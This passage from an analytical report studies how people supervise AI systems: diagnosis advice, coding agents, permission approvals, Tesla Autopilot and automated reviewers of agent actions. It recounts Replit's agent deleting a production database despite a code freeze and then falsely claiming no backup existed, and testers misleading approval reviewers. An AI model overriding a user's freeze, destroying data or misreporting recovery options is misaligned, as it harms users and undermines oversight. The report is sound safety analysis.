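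Some participants supervised the models well. A few steered the conversation back after a mistake, and one apparently withheld a piece of information to check the model's suggestions against it later. Nobody in the study was actually ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might obtain much of the information missing from users' messages, but users would not necessarily choose better among its suggestions.

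### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Members of the public may lack the knowledge to judge a medical answer, but doctors have it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

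The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss might have been larger if everyone had.

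These physicians passed the four-part test: they had the authority to ignore the advice, could write down a different diagnosis, had the case notes as independent feedback, and had the training to understand them. An analyst can therefore use the test to reject an assignment that can't work, but not to show that people will do what an assignment requires.

The scores don't show whether the physicians missed the errors or had doubts but deferred. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much correct advice helped the control group. Such advice can help a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. People who usually gain this much from advice have good reason to follow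 it.

Experience reduces but does not eliminate users' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

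A hospital therefore shouldn't count a physician's review as an independent safeguard against wrong advice. It could require physicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, though the trial in Pakistan did not test this. The trial also did not test whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it. It shows only that wrong advice still had a large effect after 20 hours of training.

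### Three ways to miss a fault

To separate the three kinds of failure, researchers need a record of what people did before they accepted a result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, collected such a record from 36 people who completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others it made an error that the automated checks caught, and in the remaining two it made a silent error that they missed. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

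They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. The table sorts the other 43 by how far each participant got:

| What the participant did | Errors | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 | Not noticing |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Not noticing |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Not noticing |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 | Misunderstanding |
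| Recognised the error but did not fix it successfully | 4 | Noticing without effective action |

Most participants who noticed nothing wrong had been checking the agent's work. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A participant could therefore obey the constraint "the user must check the code" and still hand over the faulty program.

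A more useful constraint is that the AI system must tell the user which requirements its tests cover and which they don't. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it. If a requirement is known in advance, the operator can also add an automatic test for it.

The four people in the last row may have tried to fix the error and failed, so they are weak evidence about people who notice a problem and do nothing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a clearer case from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). In that study, researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a model, and 77 people worked with it. The people who relied most on the model sometimes hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. They needed an easy way to act on their doubt, such as a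 button that sends the question to a pharmacist.

In 79% of the tasks where participants left a silent error in the program, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking users whether they are sure would therefore not have caught many of these errors. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the error and 5.8 when they missed it. This difference doesn't show that a forced delay would help, because dealing with an error also takes time.

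Training may work better here than in the trial with physicians. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent errors before this and 51% afterwards. The share who checked anything beyond the automated tests stayed at about 91%, but their checks were better targeted. But everyone received the results, so practice or a suspicion that the tasks contained traps could explain some of the improvement.

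The extra care may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that lower figure comes from only six people. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent errors, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

### Approving an agent's actions

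A programmer can test finished code but has to decide whether to approve an action before it happens, and people may treat the two tasks differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

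One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven extra actions. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Asked every time | Model screens first | User's standing rules |
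|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an extra action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The participants who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 extra actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

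Yan recruited some of this group later and did not assign them randomly, but the result was similar among the 94 participants from the randomised phase. The comparison of approval rates is weaker evidence, because people with standing rules saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category.

An action outside the task isn't necessarily unsafe either. Of the people asked every time, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many real travellers would welcome that call. Between 35% and 59% of those asked, depending on the group, approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which is more worrying, although both the timesheet and the job were imaginary.

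Doshi and colleagues expect people to read requests more carefully if they receive fewer of them. In this experiment, screening by the model reduced the number of requests by almost half but did not improve the decisions. This is only weak evidence against their view, since the study took about 11 minutes and approval fatigue probably takes longer to develop.

The result supports a constraint that operators not rely on the user's approval as the only barrier before an action that can't be undone. A firm default can be a stronger barrier. In Yan's scenario, "never" would have blocked every use of private information without stopping any necessary action, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The operator could make "never" the default and let users make narrow exceptions.

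Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an operator who judged the designs by a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in what they blocked.

### Changing the feedback

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make an agent's errors easier to find. They asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. Participants used both a standard display and a redesigned one. The standard display showed a long record of steps and screenshots. The redesigned one marked each requirement of the task with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked both lists to the evidence.

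With the new display, participants took 230 seconds on average to identify a wrong answer, down from 271. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 before. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so unsafe acceptance did not fall. They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. With 12 participants, these differences are all uncertain.

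The green ticks may explain the confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to report it as met. An office manager has the same problem when an AI assistant reports that it has checked every file.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three other language models, each from a different family. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

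This is the best evidence here that better feedback can help people who already have the relevant knowledge. The score covers all six cases, though, so it doesn't show how much less often physicians accepted the wrong advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Physicians may come to follow the light as readily as they followed the advice, which would be dangerous when all three models make the same mistake.

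More detail about uncertainty can make users' supervision worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word increased users' agreement with the AI, and that marking it for the relations within an answer discouraged them from checking elsewhere, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. An AI system that hides its contradictions may therefore remove one of the few clues users have that an answer is wrong.

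Together, these results support a constraint on the operator: any sign that an AI system's work is correct must come from something other than that system. In the pharmacy, a tick beside a drug's strength should mean that the ordering system has compared the strength with the prescription.

### Checks that people do well

Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily identified the errors that the automated checks caught. A comment explained what was wrong, and participants could not hand over a program until it passed the checks. The software supplied the feedback and blocked the unsafe action, so the user only had to make the repair.

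In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites and could approve or veto its steps. Their supervision helped avoid manipulative designs, but it narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

Pharmacy customers who compare a medicine's strength with the one on their old packet have some of the same advantages. They know what a match looks like, and the packet is independent of the assistant. Better feedback may therefore be enough for this check, provided the ordering system still refuses a wrong strength. Judging whether two medicines are safe together is more like finding a silent error.

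### From the laboratory to daily use

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a service that people choose to keep using. Half of the web agent's answers and half of the advice that some physicians received were wrong. People who encounter an error once a month will probably be less alert, so the experiments may overstate how well users supervise.

Low stakes have the opposite effect. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious task would get more checking. A customer with their own tablets may take more care than a volunteer imagining a headache, but these studies don't show which influence is stronger.

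Some of these findings are more likely than others to hold for newer models. In the physician trials and the programming study, the researchers planted the errors, so the results concern how people respond to a mistake, whichever model makes it. But if better models make fewer and subtler mistakes, the remaining ones could be harder to catch.

The sessions were also too short to show how months of supervision affect a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an AI system gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires.

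An operator can reduce these uncertainties by testing its own users. The pharmacy could occasionally show customers an order summary with the wrong strength, set the ordering system to reject any such order, and count how many customers press "confirm".

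## Records of users controlling deployed AI systems

Crash investigations and usage logs cover years of ordinary use, in which people risked their own cars and data. In an experiment, people supervise an AI system for only an hour or two and know they are being studied. The records are less controlled than experiments, because nobody decided in advance who would encounter a fault or when. Driver assistance has the longest record.

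### Drivers and Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead and keeps the car in its lane with a function called Autosteer. It is a level 2 system on the SAE scale, so a driver must supervise it at all times. In STPA terms, the driver's constraint is to brake or steer whenever Autopilot doesn't respond to a hazard.

For several years, the safety of Tesla's Autopilot depended mainly on drivers. NHTSA closed its first investigation of the system in 2017 without identifying a defect trend. Tesla's cars already checked for hands on the wheel, and drivers who ignored the alerts could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

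A second investigation, which began in 2021, ended differently. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was either not fully engaged or not involved. Of the rest, 467 fell into three groups. The last column restates each group as an unsafe control action (UCA) by the driver.

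| What happened | Crashes | Driver's UCA |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211, of which 13 fatal | Does not brake or steer in time when something is in the way |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | Leaves Autosteer on when the road is slippery |
| The driver apparently switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 | Does not steer when Autosteer is off |

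Many drivers in the first group had time to act. In 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19. Yet among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. They had a view of the road, working brakes and the authority to take over, but they weren't paying enough attention to intervene.

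These drivers had still passed Tesla's check on their engagement. A hand on the wheel is only indirect evidence that the driver is watching the road. Harrington describes people who take a reading as a sign of something it doesn't measure, and the car's software contained the same mistake.

Accidentally switching off Autosteer is a case of mode confusion. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and a driver who pushed through the resistance turned Autosteer off while the cruise control kept running. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer turned off. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically, a design that carmakers can copy without relying on drivers to be more careful.

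NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The gap led to foreseeable misuse. The name "Autopilot" may have contributed to the gap by suggesting that the driver is not in control.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, which Quartz describes as nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turns Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers still had to watch the road, but the update strengthened the car's own constraint to detect and respond to a driver who wasn't supervising.

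The update moved only part of the constraint. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate because, as Quartz reports, updated cars had crashed and the agency's own tests had raised concerns. Part of the update also still depended on the cooperation of the drivers it was meant to restrain, because they could reverse it.

### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

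In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026) and returned a $243 million verdict against it. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in summer 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending.

Most of the damages awarded against Tesla, $200 million, are punitive. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA found that Tesla's check on drivers was unusually weak compared with those of other makers of level 2 systems. But NHTSA's investigation began two years after the 2019 crash, so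 its comparison doesn't establish what was standard at the time.

Unlike a jury's percentages of fault, responsibilities in STPA don't have to add up to 100. A driver can be fully responsible for watching the road while the manufacturer is fully responsible for building a car that checks whether the driver is watching. The manufacturer's responsibility gives engineers something to design, whereas a finding that Tesla bore a third of the fault does not.

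### Approvals and interruptions

Coding agents leave more detailed records than cars because the software can log every request and every answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had switched on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

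Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, but they could have other explanations. Someone who approves everything in advance gets no requests to refuse and can intervene only by interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions results from the setting itself. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session.

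A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of the common reasons concern getting the work done. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

Approval rates are harder to interpret. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Two very different users could both approve 97% of them:

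| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safe requests rejected | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

These figures are invented, but *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real reviewer at OpenAI, a second AI agent that considers every request from Codex, the company's coding agent. It approved about 99% of them. If most requests are harmless, good supervision should produce a high approval rate.

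Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of its requests to act. This suggests that people read some of what an agent shows them. The low rejection rate for requests to act is weak evidence that they neglect the rest, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Separating the two kinds of user requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so owners of real data may reject more such commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since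 the stakes were equally low at the start.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers warn against software that learns a user's preferences from repeated approvals, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If they do, the agent could wrongly learn to stop asking for permission.

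Publicising accidents may do little to make users review agents' requests more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

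### How developers responded

Both companies moved part of the user's constraint to software. OpenAI released its reviewing agent in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 needed no approval because they stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the harm Codex can do. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and the other three went to the user.

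Anthropic built a similar reviewer and in August 2026 began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It ignores users' standing rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An analyst would add the reviewer to the control structure as a new controller and ask what feedback it gets. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. A person who reads the agent's account of its work before approving the work lacks this protection.

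Ambiguous requests still need to be clarified even when software can block actions. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but interpreted an instruction too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

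Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users choose the mode, which weakens the comparison. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer who returns to checking each command by hand when he works on live systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain serious harm more often simply because the work is riskier.

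Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Trębacz and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own system, which testers sometimes misled into approving commands. Both companies' reviewers judge each action, but an agent without access to a database can't delete it even if every judgement is wrong.

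### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He ordered a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent then deleted his live production database. Fortune (2025) reports that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

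In this report's terms, Lemkin was the user and Replit was the operator. The loss was that of the business data, and the hazard was that something could alter or erase the live database while its owner needed it unchanged. Lemkin's control action was the order to freeze.

Lemkin's order to freeze fits none of the four types of UCA. He gave it before the deletion, it was right for the situation, and he had not withdrawn it. According to SaaStr, his company, he also gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent committed the UCA when it deleted data despite the freeze. For the user's part of the diagram, the analyst needs a loss scenario in which the system doesn't carry out a safe command.

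Several faults had to combine:

| Part of the control loop | What went wrong | Constraint that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's order to the agent's actions | The freeze was an instruction that the agent could read and then not follow | During a freeze, Replit's software must reject every command that changes code or data |
| From the agent to the database | The agent worked directly on live data | Replit must not give the agent permission to change live data during development |
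| The agent's process model | Database queries came back empty, and the agent responded with destructive commands | The AI system must stop and ask when it gets an unexpected result |
| Feedback to the user | The agent said that nobody could restore the data | Replit must show which backups exist, using its own records |

The first fault explains why repeating the order achieved nothing. An eleventh warning used the same route as the first and could fail for the same reason. Lemkin found that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, which Fortune calls a protective measure. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried again on 20 July and the agent broke the new freeze within seconds.

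The third fault is the least certain. Lemkin's company writes that the agent "panicked" when it saw the empty results, and the agent used the same word in its own explanation. But a language model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason didn't cause it. Replit's logs would be better evidence of the order of events, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem. The other constraints would protect the data whatever prompted the command.

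The false statement about backups could have made the loss permanent, although it did not cause the deletion. Lemkin later restored the database. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described how to roll back changes, including those to a database. A constraint requiring users to read the documentation might therefore have spared him some alarm, but it would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database.

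A wider constraint on the user, such as a ban on letting the agent work on any project that holds live data, could have prevented the loss. That constraint fails the four-part test because the user lacked feedback. SaaStr concedes some fault but explains that it never imagined that the preview and live versions shared one database. Replit also marketed the service to people with no coding skills, who would be even less likely to ask whether the two were connected.

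Replit responded by constraining its own software. In a statement reproduced by NDTV, Masad called the deletion unacceptable, said it "should never be possible", and announced that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones. Sawers (2025) describes a later planning mode in which users can discuss a project with the agent, but the agent cannot change code or data. This mode makes the freeze a setting that the software enforces. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

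### A deletion the user could have stopped

In February 2026 a coding agent deleted another live database, belonging to DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers. The user contributed more to this deletion than in the previous case. The school's founder, Grigorev, says in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the incident was his own fault.

He was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers by consulting a file that lists what exists. Events unfolded like this:

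1. The agent advised him to keep the new website separate from the school's live system. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the file on the old one. Terraform registered that nothing existed and began to create duplicates. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realised that something was wrong and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old file and gave the agent the archive that contained it.
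4. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the live system. He didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. He thought that sounded logical and let it run.

Grigorev committed at least two unsafe control actions (UCAs). He put two projects under one setup when one of them was live, and he did not stop the destroy command when the file listed the live system. He let the command run because he believed the file listed only duplicates.

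The user caught the first mistake when he saw a list of what Terraform was about to create. Before the deletion, he saw a sentence explaining why the method was tidy, but no list of what would be deleted. He had the same knowledge both times but supervised well only when the feedback named the things affected. This supports a constraint that the AI system must show exactly what a destructive command will delete before running it.

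The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, restored the database after 24 hours from a copy that Grigorev could not see. One table held 1.9 million rows. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself, which is a reasonable constraint for an engineer who can read a plan. He also turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so the data no longer depends on him noticing every mistake.

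### What incident records leave out

Neither deletion shows how often agents destroy databases, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a deletion. The record on cars has the same gap, even after years of regulation. NHTSA explains that Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags went off in 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data.

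Tesla hears about more of its crashes than most other makers of level 2 systems, which relied mainly on customers to report them, so crash counts alone could make Tesla look worse. NHTSA thought that this did not fully explain the difference and based its findings on how the crashes happened. Without knowing how much the systems were used, investigators can establish that a hazard was visible for ten seconds and the driver did not brake, but not how much safer or more dangerous the road became.

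Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. A model classified the actions, some of which may have been tests.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents and has published examples from it, such as an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction. An analyst can use these examples to write loss scenarios, but can't tell from them how many incidents the log contains. Anthropic's figures on approvals and dangerous commands appeared in its announcement of the product meant to replace manual approval. A company has less reason to publish a test that its product failed, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

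Accounts from individuals are a selective sample for other reasons. Lemkin had a large audience and was documenting his project in public, and Grigorev writes a newsletter. A firm that lost its customers' records in the same way might not disclose it publicly.

Public incident databases inherit these biases. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grigorev's case relies on two reports, one of which is his own article. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-written summary, attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Both explanations are compatible with his account, but an analyst could not reconstruct from such summaries what he believed when he let the command run. Several reports of the same event also do not count as separate pieces of evidence.

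Near misses are the largest omission from these records. A driver who looks up in time has no crash to report, and a user who rejects a dangerous command has no accident to post about. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Accident records therefore capture failures of supervision but few successes, which makes users look like worse controllers than they are. Anthropic has described some near misses that its automatic reviewer caught, including commands that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. Its logs also record when users interrupt. If developers noted which interruptions stopped a harmful action, analysts could begin to count the accidents that users prevent.
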